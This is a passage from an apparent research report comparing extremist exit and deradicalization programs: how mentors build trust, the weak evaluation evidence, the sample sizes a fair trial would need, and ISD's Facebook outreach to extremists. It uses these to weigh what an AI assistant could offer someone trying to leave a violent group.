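The Danish city of Aarhus takes a different approach, which Hedayah's *The Aarhus Model* describes as a collaboration between the police and the municipality, built on existing crime prevention. According to The Local's *Denmark's 'soft' model for converting jihadists* (2015), relatives, friends, police officers, social workers and youth club leaders can refer someone. That person can then get a mentor and help with education, work and housing. One mentor, Mads, worked with a young man who had come back shaken from Syria. In a report by the newspaper Dawn, Mads said he aimed to stop the man from going back and to get him to finish his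 education, and neither aim was about the man's beliefs.

Britain runs Channel for people at risk of radicalization and the Desistance and Disengagement Programme mainly for people on probation after terrorism offenses. In Channel, a panel led by the local authority reviews each referral and offers voluntary support, which the person, or a child's parent, can turn down. Taking part in the Desistance and Disengagement Programme can be a condition of release, and people who then refuse can be sent back to prison.

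In Saudi Arabia, participants are already in state custody, and clerics try to correct their understanding of Islam. Zeuthen writes that Saudi Arabia treats radicalization as a wrong interpretation of the Quran, while Scandinavian programs pay less attention to ideology and often measure success by whether people conform to national norms. Exit Sweden doesn't fully fit this contrast, because it wants its clients to give up the ideology but mostly avoids arguing about it.

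| Program | Who enters | What it offers | How long | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT-Germany | Far-right activists who make contact themselves | Counseling, safety measures, contacts with employers and psychologists | 2–4 years on average | Belief |
| Exit Sweden | Mostly far-right members and former members; some come through social services, schools or family | A coach, practical help, therapy, support for relatives | As long as the client needs | Belief, largely by way of behavior |
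| Aarhus | People at risk and returned fighters, whom relatives or professionals refer | Risk assessment, counseling, a mentor, help with education, work and housing | Varies by case | Behavior |
| Channel | People at risk, whom schools, police and others refer | A mentor, help with education, health or housing | Varies by case | Both |
| Desistance and Disengagement Programme | Mainly terrorism offenders, whom the authorities refer | Mentoring, psychological support, theological and ideological advice | Varies; compulsion ends with the legal conditions | Behavior, with work on belief |
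| Saudi program | Detainees whom the state selects | Religious classes, counseling, money, help finding a spouse | Weeks of classes, then supervision | Belief |

Participants who came voluntarily and can leave at any time have less reason to pretend than those whose release depends on giving the right answers. C is like a voluntary participant when talking to an assistant, provided that C does not think it will tell the police.

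### A mentor's work, step by step

At EXIT-Germany, the first emails and phone calls gradually turn into meetings, according to The Local. At Exit Sweden, nearly all the former clients Ramboll interviewed got a call or an appointment within a week, and several thought a longer wait would have made them less likely to leave their group. One said they were still partly involved in it at the time.

In the first conversation, the coach looks for a doubt that the person can't voice among comrades, because a member who doubts becomes a security risk. Jeff told Christensen that if a visitor wonders whether the movement will ever win, he mentions what he and his friends used to say when he was a Nazi 15 years earlier. The visitor replies that members still say the same thing. Jeff remarks that perhaps not much has happened in 15 years, and asks where the visitor expects to be in another 15. In his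 view, visitors tell themselves to quit without him saying it.

A long assessment follows. Fryshuset's (2019) method manual for its work with people leaving gangs and extremist movements describes one that lasts about three months. Two members of staff, at least one of whom should be a former member of such a group, find out about the client's social network, drug use, motivation and enemies. They compare the client's story with what they know of such groups, because the part the client leaves out may be the most important. Some clients don't really want to change and have merely fallen out with their gang. Others need drug treatment first. After the three months, the staff decide whether to continue. In Finland, Diakonissalaitos' *Exit-toiminnan asiakastyön menetelmät* (2025) likewise puts an assessment of needs before the work on change.

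Building trust usually takes longer than giving advice. One of Jeff's clients took six months to ask for his opinion and say he would consider it. Until then, they worked out and went to the supermarket, and Jeff hadn't really tried to change anything. Exit's coaches like weightlifting because a person under a heavy barbell depends on the one standing next to them, and because the two don't have to sit face to face and talk. Mads, the mentor in Aarhus, began with football. If a client never comes to trust their coach at Exit, the program assigns another one.

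Coaches also help clients with practical tasks, such as finding a flat, writing a CV, getting a driving license or planning a weekly budget. Some clients need more basic help. One man had spent his life in institutions and didn't know how to go into a shop. Another froze in a crowded restaurant in central Stockholm, where he was afraid without his old comrades. Jeff pretended not to know what to order and asked the staff obvious questions to show the client that asking was normal. Fryshuset's manual treats such help as both a service and a way to build the relationship.

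The coaches are careful about discussing ideology, for several reasons. Jeff thinks that people deny the Holocaust partly to infuriate him, and that responding to the provocation gives them control of the conversation. A debate also lets the client classify the coach as a friend or an enemy. The manual adds that a client who is told what is right and wrong may simply agree without changing their mind. A polite user who loses an argument with an assistant may do the same.

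Instead, coaches work on black-and-white thinking through everyday subjects. Jeff told a client that his girlfriend wants to clean after two days, while he notices the dirt after two weeks, and that they discuss it because neither is wrong. He then applied the same idea to passengers who behave badly on the subway, saying that hitting everyone who fell short of their standards would take a lifetime and land both him and the client in jail. This indirectly challenges an ideology that holds everybody to one standard, without making the client defend it. Christensen thinks insights reached through such gradual questioning are harder to reject than ready-made answers.

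Ideology eventually comes up, often because the client raises it. Several of Ramboll's interviewees tried out new opinions on their coach before telling their families, and some got help working out why they no longer agreed with the group. EXIT-Germany addresses ideology more directly. In *The Message*, Krause, Wagner and Wichmann (2023) describe structured reflection on the client's past and beliefs, including a writing workshop. They count an exit as complete only when the person has overcome the ideology. Both programs are open about their purpose. Ramboll's interviewees knew from the start that Exit wanted them to leave the movement and its ideas behind, and several said this openness made them feel safe.

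Setbacks are normal. When a client's motivation is low, Fryshuset's manual advises coaches to work only on the relationship, because talking about motivation will seem tiresome and pointless. If the client never becomes motivated, the program ends the case. Coaches don't always agree about how strict to be. Gunnar, a former gang member, wanted clients who manipulate staff to face immediate consequences, while Jeff remembered a boy he had frightened away. Old reactions can last for years. A woman called Kate told Christensen that she still flew into rages over small things ten years after leaving.

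Exit work has no obvious end. In the last part of Fryshuset's method, coach and client review the original assessment for anything they missed, such as bullying or an old grief. Most of Ramboll's interviewees still didn't consider themselves finished with what they had been through. One of Jeff's colleagues thought he would find it hard to let go of a violent client who had formed his first real bond with him, and wondered when the treatment would end.

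This work takes a lot of staff time. Exit Sweden had three coaches in 2020 and helped 12 to 19 clients a year from 2015 to 2019, or roughly four to six per coach. Clients could also phone at short notice. Software could be available in that way to far more people, but it would be hard to write down everything the coaches do. *Impact Assessment Practices of Intervention Providers Supporting Leaving Extremism* (Maiberg, 2025) found that practitioners tend to work from professional intuition.

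### Former extremists as mentors

Many programs employ former members of extremist groups. Several of Christensen's interviewees were deeply ashamed of their past and felt that a coach with the same past could not condemn them. One said that the coach's insight was "not something he has read in a book". An assistant's knowledge of extremist groups comes entirely from text, so it can't offer this kind of insight.

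Former members also know things that outsiders don't. When staff discussed whether to accept a man who had moved between Swedish cities, Gunnar explained why a gang member might have had to leave Malmö and why the man's rank made drug dealing unlikely. And a former member with an ordinary job shows that leaving is possible.

The shared past has drawbacks too. It can keep the extremist group at the center of every conversation, so Exit introduces clients to other staff as they progress. Harsh words also hurt more from a former member of the movement. Fryshuset generally wants coaches to have been free of crime and drugs for several years, and to have lost any manipulative habits from their earlier life. EXIT-Germany sends somebody with former extremists to their first public talks and discusses the talks afterwards.

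By 2020, only one of Exit Sweden's three coaches had a far-right past, so the program evidently doesn't think every client needs a former extremist as a coach. CREST found several plausible benefits in the research but no clear-cut evaluation of whether former extremists make the work more effective. The evidence is stronger that clients have to trust whoever offers to help them leave. That person may be a former neo-Nazi, but CREST found that relatives and friends are sometimes the most successful.

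### The working parts

Suppose C writes to an assistant that the struggle is going nowhere. The assistant could do much of what Jeff does in a first conversation, asking what C expected when joining, what has changed and where C will be in 15 years, without telling C what to conclude. It couldn't say that it once believed the same things. And by the second or third month of an exit program, most of the important work would happen offline.

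| Working part | Does an assistant have it? | What this means for C |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary motive | Has it | C started the conversation and can stop at any time. The assistant can't easily check whether C's story is true. |
| Trust over time | Could imitate it in part | It can be patient, available and, with a memory, consistent. It shares no risk with C and can't stand next to the barbell. |
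| Practical help | Could imitate it in part | It can help with a CV, a budget or a letter to a landlord. It can't accompany C or keep C safe. |
| New social ties | Lacks them | It can suggest a club or a course, but C has to meet the people there. |
| Ideological discussion | Has it | It can discuss doctrine for hours, which is probably what C needs least. |
| Supervision of staff | Lacks it in an ordinary chat | No colleague knows C's case or notices when the conversation goes wrong. |

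Supervision is easy to overlook because clients rarely see it. At Exit, two coaches meet each new client and then discuss the case with colleagues. Jeff could use his mistake with the 14-year-old to warn Gunnar against being too harsh. If an assistant frightens C away, the company probably won't know why C stopped writing.

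## What evaluations of exit programs and mentoring have measured

Copying what mentors do only makes sense if mentors make a difference. Nearly thirty years after the first Norwegian exit project, researchers still can't say with much confidence how much difference such programs make. Most research on exit work describes how it runs, and few studies compare people who went through a program with similar people who didn't. Most members of extremist groups eventually leave, so it is easy to credit a program with departures that would have happened without it.

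### What the reviews found

*Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming* (McBride, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review, meaning that it searched the literature by a fixed procedure and applied the same entry rules to every study. Of the 2,464 articles it screened, 37 dealt directly with evaluation. Ten of these discuss how programs should be evaluated, and another ten are desk reviews, which rely mainly on news reports and public documents. Nine are based on interviews, and three are by current or former staff. Only five use quantitative data, and they cover four evaluations, three of them in Sri Lanka.

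Most of the interview studies reached mixed or vague conclusions, while the self-evaluations were overwhelmingly positive. In Turkey, for example, more than 60 percent of the militants who met with program officers reportedly decided to leave their group. The police department that ran the program supplied the data, and one of the researchers worked for the program. McBride and colleagues think some evaluations with negative results probably went unpublished. They didn't combine the findings, because the programs and the measures differed too much.

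The CREST review of research since 2017, by Morrison and colleagues (2021), reached somewhat more hopeful conclusions. It analyzed 29 documents in full, chosen from more than 83,000, and concluded that programs generally do seem to have benefits and that most participants report or show some improvement. But it couldn't identify which parts of a program were responsible, because nearly every program combines several. This limitation is the most important point for someone designing an assistant, since software could copy only a few of the parts.

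*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies published up to 2019. On average, deradicalization was harder to carry out and less effective than disengagement and social reintegration. The components that studies most often described as successful were education, vocational training and socializing. Religious education and online attempts to challenge violent ideologies had a poorer record. A good relationship between client and practitioner helped, as did involving supportive relatives. The reviewers warn that the underlying studies have substantial weaknesses, but a check of research from 2020 to 2024 largely supported their findings.

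This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an assistant can argue people out of extremism, because arguing about ideology online is the part of exit work an assistant could most easily take over. The comparison is loose, however, because no one assigned similar people to a theology class or a carpentry course and then followed both groups. Programs that teach religion may get more committed participants, and finishing a course is much easier to record than a change of mind.

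Baumgardner-Zuzik, DeYoung and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 studies for the US Agency for International Development. Their *Preventing/Countering Violent Extremism Systematic Mixed Methods Review* sorted the studies into seven theories of how a program is supposed to work and rated the evidence for each. None got the top rating, "mature". Fixed curricula and case management, in which staff draw up a plan for each person and follow it from assessment to exit, got the second-highest rating. The only randomized trial concerned the communities that receive former extremists, not the former extremists themselves.

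The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy, sets the strictest rules. Its reviewers accept evidence of an effect only from experiments and from strong quasi-experiments, which compare groups that were not formed at random. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) found 47 eligible studies of how practitioners carry out case management but none that properly tested whether it works. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) mapped 70 studies. Sixteen were randomized experiments, so trials are possible in this field, but most of the 70 were about policing, and none measured whether extremists reoffended.

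The newest Campbell review, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children and Adolescents* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025), covers work with people up to 19 outside the criminal justice system. That includes people like User B, the lonely 17-year-old. Of the 29 studies it found, one tested effectiveness. In that study (Kolbe, 2019), at-risk young people attended a group program, and some also got individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 80 percent lower for those with the extra support (odds ratio 0.18). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.90, so the benefit could be very large or slight, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be serious. Even so, this test of extra personal help at home is the best comparison available for B.

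Only one of these reviews, *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism* (Jugl, Lösel and colleagues, 2021), produced an average effect. It combined nine evaluations and found a mean Cohen's *d* of 0.50. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

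Most of the nine evaluations were not about exit work, which makes the medium effect less encouraging. Only two, both from Sri Lanka, dealt purely with people who had already belonged to a violent group. The one randomized trial tested a 100-minute lecture and discussion for students in Pakistan. Five of the nine had no comparison group. Attitudes and behavior did not always improve together. In a Kenyan course, attitudes improved a great deal (*d* = 1.09) while a measure of behavior got worse (*d* = −0.59).

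| Review | Subject | Studies | Finding on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST (2021) | Leaving extremism, research since 2017 | 29 in full | Probably some benefit; unclear from which parts |
| Jugl and colleagues (2021) | Prevention at all levels | 9 | Medium average effect, mostly from weak designs |
| McBride and colleagues (2022) | Evaluations of reintegration | 37 | Little known about which programs work |
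| Sydes and colleagues (2023) | Criminal justice measures | 70 | None measured extremist reoffending |
| Baumgardner-Zuzik and colleagues (2024) | Disengagement through to reintegration | 25 | Good theory, thin evidence |
| Lewis and colleagues (2024) | Case management | 47 | No eligible test |
| Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025) | Tertiary prevention | 17 | Practical and social help did better than work on ideology |
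| Lewis and colleagues (2025) | People up to 19, outside criminal justice | 29 | One test, with serious risk of bias |

The number of studies in a review is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn from it. Seventy studies don't help User C, the frightened member of a violent group, if they measure something else. A larger synthesis may help. Valdebenito and Eisner (2025), two Cambridge criminologists, have published a *Protocol* for a meta-analysis of attempts to prevent or reverse violent radicalization.

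### The former Tamil Tigers

The strongest study of people who had belonged to a violent group comes from Sri Lanka. After the army defeated the separatist Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, in 2009, the government put former members through rehabilitation in detention centers. Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues compared 490 former members who received the full program, including schooling, vocational training and psychological support, with 111 who received a minimal version.

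Both groups answered questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of a year. Five of the questions measured support for violent extremism and eleven measured feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. Support for extremism fell further among those in the full program. Jugl and colleagues put the effect at *d* = 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.71. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the full program did better than about two thirds of those in the minimal one.

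The same researchers then surveyed 179 former participants after their release, along with 144 members of the same communities who had never belonged to the Tigers. The former participants held less extreme views than the other community members (*d* = 0.64). Those who stayed in touch with their old network held more extreme views than those who didn't. This fits what exit counselors believe about new social ties, but it could also mean that people with more extreme views prefer to keep their old friends.

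The Tigers had just lost a war, and McBride and colleagues ask whether the improvement was due to rehabilitation or to the end of the organization. Defeat could well explain why support for violence fell overall, but it can't easily explain why it fell further in one group, since both groups had lost the same war.

A more serious problem is that people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Those in the minimal program were about four years older on average, 29 against 25, and the groups may have differed in other ways too. In an earlier evaluation of Tiger rehabilitation, with 1,906 participants and a comparison group of 152, the army considered the comparison group more dangerous because its members had been more active in the movement. If something similar happened in the later study, the full program may have had the easier cases.

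The participants also had good reason to be careful with their answers, since the government that had defeated them was holding them. This matters less in the first comparison, because everyone was in detention. It matters a lot in the second, because former detainees may well be more guarded about violence than neighbors who have never been locked up, and that alone could make them look more moderate. That survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether their views had changed.

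Even if the whole effect is real, C's situation is different, because the Tigers had no organization to return to and no commanders left to punish them for leaving, while C has to worry about both. The study also measured attitudes, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would otherwise have gone back to violence.

### Programs in Australia and Britain

PRISM, the Proactive Integrated Support Model, works with prisoners in the Australian state of New South Wales who have terrorism convictions or whom staff consider at risk of radicalization. Cherney and Belton had outside researchers review staff case notes and risk assessments for signs of change, such as better coping skills or weaker commitment to extremist beliefs. The researchers had both types of document for 11 participants and only case notes for three more. These 14 people were most of the 18 who had taken part in the program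 by then.

The notes contained more signs of disengagement for participants who engaged with PRISM more often. Cherney and Belton rightly didn't claim that the program caused the change. A prisoner who is already losing interest in the extremist cause will probably attend more sessions. More sessions also produce more notes, which gives staff more chances to record something good. A later study by the same researchers, summarized by Baumgardner-Zuzik and colleagues, rated participants in two Australian programs on a five-point scale. Participants with longer and more frequent contact again showed more progress, but the study could not establish whether the contact caused it.

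Cherney also interviewed PRISM's participants and staff. Participants said they coped better and understood their own offenses better. But some potential participants stayed away because they distrusted the staff or worried about the legal consequences of what they might say, so the people an evaluator can study are the less suspicious ones. C might have the same worry about talking to a chatbot.

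Britain's Channel program, which supports about 500 people a year according to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*, is much larger than PRISM. Neither of the Campbell reviews by Lewis and colleagues includes an evaluation of Channel with a good comparison group, though a published one should have qualified for one of them. The public gets counts instead. According to a government statement, UK Parliament's *Prevent Statistics 2025*, almost 6,000 people have turned away from radicalization since 2015 with help from Prevent, the wider policy to which Channel belongs. The Week gives a later official claim of more than 6,400 people.

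We can't tell from either count how many of these people would have turned away without help. The records are a poor basis for estimating this because staff have not recorded case outcomes consistently, as the Home Office's *User guide to individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* acknowledges. Until May 2024, staff also kept referrals and Channel cases in two separate databases. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) says the government evaluates the tool that staff use to assess referrals. That evaluation can show at most whether Prevent selects the right people, not whether the support helps them.

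The Desistance and Disengagement Programme began in October 2016 as a pilot for people on probation after terrorism convictions, according to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (updated May 2026). Probation is a form of community corrections, and the map by Sydes and colleagues contains no studies of community corrections programs. The published reviews therefore include no controlled test of this program, one of the few in which people can be sent back to prison for refusing to take part.

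### Why success rates mislead

Many programs publish a success rate. The founder of the Saudi program reported that 86.17 percent of its participants succeeded and 13.83 percent relapsed. The figures add up to 100 percent because success apparently meant not returning to prison. By that measure, a man released last month counts as a success along with one who has stayed out for ten years. The Interior Ministry, which ran the program, supplied both figures, and the study doesn't specify the period they cover.

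Recidivism, a return to offending, can mean a new arrest, a new conviction or known involvement with an extremist group, and each definition gives a different rate. McBride and colleagues found that most of the evaluations they read didn't define success. Of the few that did, some defined it as avoiding recidivism but didn't define recidivism.

The charity EXIT-Germany has reported a relapse rate of about 3 percent among the more than 500 people it has helped leave the far right. If its figure covers only the exits it considers complete, someone who stopped answering the phone after four months would not be counted. The charity will also miss some relapses, because a former client who starts drinking with his old friends again is unlikely to report it.

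Rates like this also reflect who gets into a program. Suppose 100 members of a group have doubts. Forty are determined to leave, and one in ten of these will drift back. The other sixty are undecided, and half of them will drift back. A program that accepts only the determined forty will have a relapse rate of 10 percent, against 50 percent for everyone else, even if it does nothing useful for them. Actual programs such as EXIT-Germany and Exit Sweden also screen for motivation, often for good reasons. Screening saves staff time, but it would improve the figures even if the counseling had no effect.

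Evaluations that rely on the judgment of clients or staff may overstate progress. Clients who like their counselor may say what they think the counselor hopes to hear, and prisoners who want parole have a stronger reason to do so. Staff want to see progress in someone they have worked with for two years. Lewis and colleagues (2024) found little agreement among practitioners about how to interpret a change in a client.

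*Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that only about half of practitioners measure progress with standard tools or criteria set in advance. Maiberg's own study rests on interviews with 12 practitioners in Europe and North America, who differed even on what the main terms mean. She recalls a well-known terrorism scholar angrily telling her that people who claim success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about". That is too harsh on counselors who have watched clients rebuild their lives, though they can't tell from this alone whether those clients would have recovered anyway.

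A program's assessment of itself can differ greatly from an outside evaluation. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a unit of the British government, examined a set of British counter-extremism projects. It judged the vast majority ineffective, though many had claimed a success rate of over 90 percent in their own evaluations, according to The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes 'ineffective'*.

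Some biases make programs look less effective than they are. Police may watch participants more closely than other former extremists and so catch more of their offenses. A program that takes the hardest cases will have a worse record than one that avoids them, even if its work is just as good. We can't tell from a reoffending rate alone which bias is largest.

### How often released terrorists reoffend

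A program can also succeed easily when reoffending is rare. In *Re-offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (2020), Andrew Silke and John Morrison reported that Britain released 196 people with terrorism convictions between 2013 and 2019, and that six of them, about 3 percent, had a new terrorism conviction. Also in 2020, Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5 percent of 557 people with jihadist convictions in Belgium had returned to terrorism.

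These rates are probably a little too low, because some of the people had not been free for long and undetected offenses don't lead to convictions. The rates also include some people who will have gone through a program in prison or on probation, so they don't show how often people reoffend without help. But if anything like 3 to 5 percent is normal, the fact that a program's participants hardly ever reoffend is not much evidence that the program works.

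PRISM had 18 participants. If a program of that size had no effect and each participant had a 3 percent chance of reoffending, the chance that none of them reoffended would still be about 58 percent (0.97 to the power of 18).

EXIT-Germany's 3 percent and the British 3 percent concern different outcomes, so the match doesn't show that the charity makes no difference. The British figure counts new terrorism convictions among former prisoners. EXIT-Germany is concerned with people going back to a movement, which requires no crime and which many more people might do without help. A fair comparison would need far-right members who wanted to leave, got no help, and were followed for the same number of years using the same definition of relapse.

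### How many people a fair test needs

Even with a perfect comparison group, a study must be very large to detect an effect on a rare outcome. For example, a program that cut reoffending from 5 percent to 2.5 percent would be well worth funding, but a small study could easily miss the effect.

Researchers usually want a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power), and they accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (its significance level). With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

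*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900*

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The middle part measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference between the rates. Because the difference is so small, dividing by its square makes the result very large.

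With 900 people in each group, about 45 would reoffend without the program and about 22 with it, a gap that chance seldom produces. With 100 in each group, about five would reoffend without the program and two or three with it. One extra arrest would noticeably change the result, and the study would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the benefit.

At 12 to 19 clients a year, Exit Sweden would need roughly 50 to 75 years to enroll 900 people in the study, and it would have to find another 900 to go without help. Channel could enroll 900 people in under two years, but most of them have never committed a terrorist offense and very few ever will. If Channel cut the risk of a terrorist offense from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, a study would need about 9,400 people in each group, more than Channel has supported since 2015.

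Researchers so often use questionnaires because they can detect effects with small samples. A study needs only about 100 people per group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.40 on a scale of extremist attitudes, the size Jugl and colleagues calculated for Sri Lanka. Attitudes are worth measuring, and deradicalization in the strict sense means changing them. But "Sarah", the former neo-Nazi, became more involved in her group while her doubts were growing, and a questionnaire at that stage might have recorded her as improving.

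Evaluators could measure outcomes that fall between questionnaire answers and terrorist attacks, such as how many clients are still in contact with their old group after a year, how many have moved away, or how many have a job. These outcomes are much more common than new offenses, so smaller studies could detect a change in them. They also better match C's goal of getting out safely. But programs would first have to agree on definitions. CREST's *Measuring Progress in a CVE Program* notes that such measures have developed slowly, even though many programs have run for over a decade.

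### Mentoring

A sustained AI intervention would mostly imitate a mentor, but nobody has isolated the effect of mentoring alone on extremists. Baumgardner-Zuzik and colleagues found 14 studies of programs that combine training, mentoring and sometimes money, more than for any other approach, yet they rated the evidence "immature", the lowest grade. None of the 14 was purely quantitative, and most of the programs offered mentoring alongside other kinds of help.

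The limited evidence comes largely from interviews. Prisoners in the PRISM study valued religious mentoring because it made them feel that staff cared about them, so its value to them may have had little to do with theology. Ramboll's interviewees at Exit Sweden spoke well of their coaches. In *Preventing Violent Extremism through Mentoring?*, Bourgeois-Guérin, Saules and colleagues (2025) studied a mentoring program that a clinical team in Quebec developed for people involved in extremism. They see promise in the approach but point out that the field has few clear benchmarks and that people in the field have seldom asked participants for their views.

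Mentoring of young people at risk of ordinary crime has much better evidence behind it, because researchers have run controlled trials. Patrick Tolan and colleagues combined 46 studies for a 2013 Campbell review, 27 of which had randomly assigned young people to a mentor or a comparison group. The average effect on delinquency was about *d* = 0.2. If half of the young people without a mentor got into trouble, an effect of that size would mean that a little over 40 percent of those with a mentor did. The benefit is modest but worth having, and it comes from designs that deal with the selection problem.

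Other work is less encouraging. A 2007 review by Darrick Jolliffe and David Farrington for the British government estimated that mentoring cut reoffending by 4 to 11 percent. Most of that estimated benefit came from the weaker studies, and the best ones found no significant reduction. Mentoring worked better when mentors met the people they mentored at least once a week and for longer each time. Lewis and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons from other kinds of violence and found one review of mentoring that met their criteria, with mixed results.

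A London probation scheme provides indirect evidence on using former extremists as mentors. From 2013, peer mentors, some of them former offenders, gave people on probation individual support. The Cabinet Office's *Justice Data Lab Analysis* compared participants with a matched group and found no significant difference in how many reoffended, how often or how soon. A shared past was evidently not enough to produce a clear effect, but these were ordinary offenders, and peer mentors may matter more to someone leaving a closed movement.

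Good relationships don't guarantee good outcomes either. *Progress not perfection*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that funds trials of ways to prevent youth violence, describes a recent batch of evaluations in which children took part, formed relationships with adults and said they liked the programs. The changes in their behavior were small and uncertain, and many children had received far fewer sessions than planned. A company testing an assistant on users like B could easily mistake a good relationship for a good outcome, because it can see at once whether B enjoys the conversations but may never learn whether B joined anything.

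How much of this carries over to extremism is a matter of judgment. Exit clients often need the same things as young offenders, including a reliable adult, a reason to stay in school and different friends. They may also need protection from their former friends and help giving up an elaborate set of beliefs, which youth mentors rarely deal with. An assistant could talk with someone every week, or every day, at almost no cost. But the trials tested meetings with a person, so they don't show whether frequent contact with software would have any of the same effect.

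### Not shown to work, or shown not to work

The case for trying rests partly on the premise that exit work helps people leave. Studies of named programs have not shown this to the standard doctors would expect of a new drug, but they haven't shown it to be false either. That would take a study that was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit and didn't find one, and no such study exists. Lewis and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the lack of research on work with young people doesn't mean that the programs fail, or that police and courts would do better. Even the London result doesn't prove that peer mentoring is useless, because a study can miss a small benefit.

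The premise is more likely true than not, at least in a weak form. The Sri Lankan comparison and the trials of youth mentoring both give it some support, and former clients describe specific help that they could not have got elsewhere. The evidence is better for practical and social help than for work on ideology, but it is thin for both, and any estimate of the share of attacks a given program prevents is a guess.

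How strong the evidence has to be depends on what an assistant does with it. If C asks how to leave and the assistant names an exit program that turns out to be mediocre, C loses very little. C can phone once and never call again, and a counselor who hears about threats can at least think about C's safety. Demanding a trial with 1,800 participants before passing on a phone number would be unreasonable. Doctors and teachers routinely refer people to services with weaker evidence than that.

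To justify a sustained intervention by the assistant itself, the developer would have to know which parts of a mentor's work produce the benefit, and no review has been able to separate them. The limited evidence available favors schooling, jobs, companionship and family, most of which an assistant can only encourage.

Large AI companies reach more people than any exit program. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could probably find 900 people for each half of a trial within weeks. But it couldn't learn which of them later left an extremist group or committed a crime without following them up outside the chat, and many of them would regard that as surveillance.

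## What human counselors have achieved by contacting extremists online

Exit programs mostly see people who contact them or are referred by a relative, teacher or police officer. Someone who reads extremist forums and has told nobody may never meet a counselor, and Blasiak calls reaching such people a persistent challenge. Since the mid-2010s, a few organizations have tried to reach them online through private messages or advertisements beside extremist search results. Like AI assistants, these organizations communicated by text with people who didn't know them.

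### Writing to strangers on Facebook

Extremist recruiters often follow up public posts with private messages. ISD, which later tested the ten chatbots, wanted to know whether people who oppose extremism could do the same. *One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a 2015 pilot in which former extremists sent 76 messages to people who openly sympathized with violent groups. Recipients read over 60 percent of the messages, and 59 percent of those who read one reacted, though blocking the sender also counted as a reaction. One person refused help, then wrote back a week later to ask for it. The pilot was too short to measure any lasting change.

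A larger project followed, funded by Facebook. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) explains how ISD chose whom to contact. Researchers listed public Facebook pages that attracted far-right or Islamist extremists and found over 42,000 people who had commented on them. Software searched the comments for violent and dehumanizing language, which left about 7,000 people, nearly all of them far-right. Staff then examined 1,600 profiles by hand. They rated how strongly each person seemed to believe in the ideology, how involved and how capable of violence the person was, and whether the person had friends outside the movement. Because the software found few Islamists in Britain, the researchers also searched for them manually.

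ISD ended up with 814 candidates. Of the far-right candidates, 72 percent were over 45, while 77 percent of the Islamists were under 30. The ten people who wrote to them were professional counselors, former extremists and survivors of extremist attacks. Each writer received a profile of the candidate beforehand and could try to make contact twice. ISD staff checked the conversations daily, and the writers had regular supervision sessions.

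The writers contacted 569 people and didn't have time for the rest. Of the 569, 112 replied and 76 had a "sustained" conversation, meaning at least five messages. Eight conversations contained a sign of possible impact, in that the person said the exchange had challenged or changed their views, suggested it had improved their behavior online, or asked to continue by phone or in person.

ISD reports the eight as one in ten sustained conversations. They are also one in 71 of the people contacted, the more useful figure for anyone planning a similar project. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that people who express regret may be insincere. They add that two in five of those who said their minds may have changed stopped posting extremist content on their own pages. With only eight conversations, that is two or three people, and they may have continued posting it in private.

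The study had no comparison group, although the 245 candidates nobody had time to contact could have served as a rough one. If they had also posted less after a few months, there would be weaker evidence that the messages made a difference. ISD instead compared its 20 percent response rate with the roughly 3 percent that marketing emails get. That comparison does show that many people with extremist views will answer a stranger.

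### Which messages worked

The writer with the longest and most promising conversations began by asking recipients about the extremist material they were sharing, then raised a mild objection, such as not understanding why there is so much violence in the world. More forceful writers also got replies, but fewer of their conversations showed signs of impact. Small talk, such as a remark about a recipient's passion for Jane Austen, seldom led to a long exchange, and all eight promising conversations dealt with extremism directly.

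This supports the method of Jeff, the coach at Exit Sweden, who asks new visitors questions and lets them draw their own conclusions. The evidence on tone is weak, though. Far-right candidates replied more often to an argumentative opening and Islamists to a thoughtful one, but the writers chose their own tones and used some much more than others, and a skilled writer may do well in any tone.

Results varied widely between writers. The best one got replies from 46 percent of the people contacted and turned 83 percent of those replies into sustained conversations, one of which ran to more than 500 exchanges. For several others, the rate of sustained conversations was 5 to 12 percent. The best writer also answered fastest, and the people contacted tended to lose interest when a reply came late. Former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply but held the fewest conversations, because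 they had other jobs.

The writers did not announce that they worked for a counter-extremism project, but they had to say so if anyone asked why they were writing. Seven people asked. Six broke off contact after hearing the answer, and the seventh continued aggressively. People who ask that question may already be suspicious, so the answer may not be the only reason the six broke off contact. Exit Sweden's clients found such openness reassuring, but unlike ISD's candidates, they had come for help.

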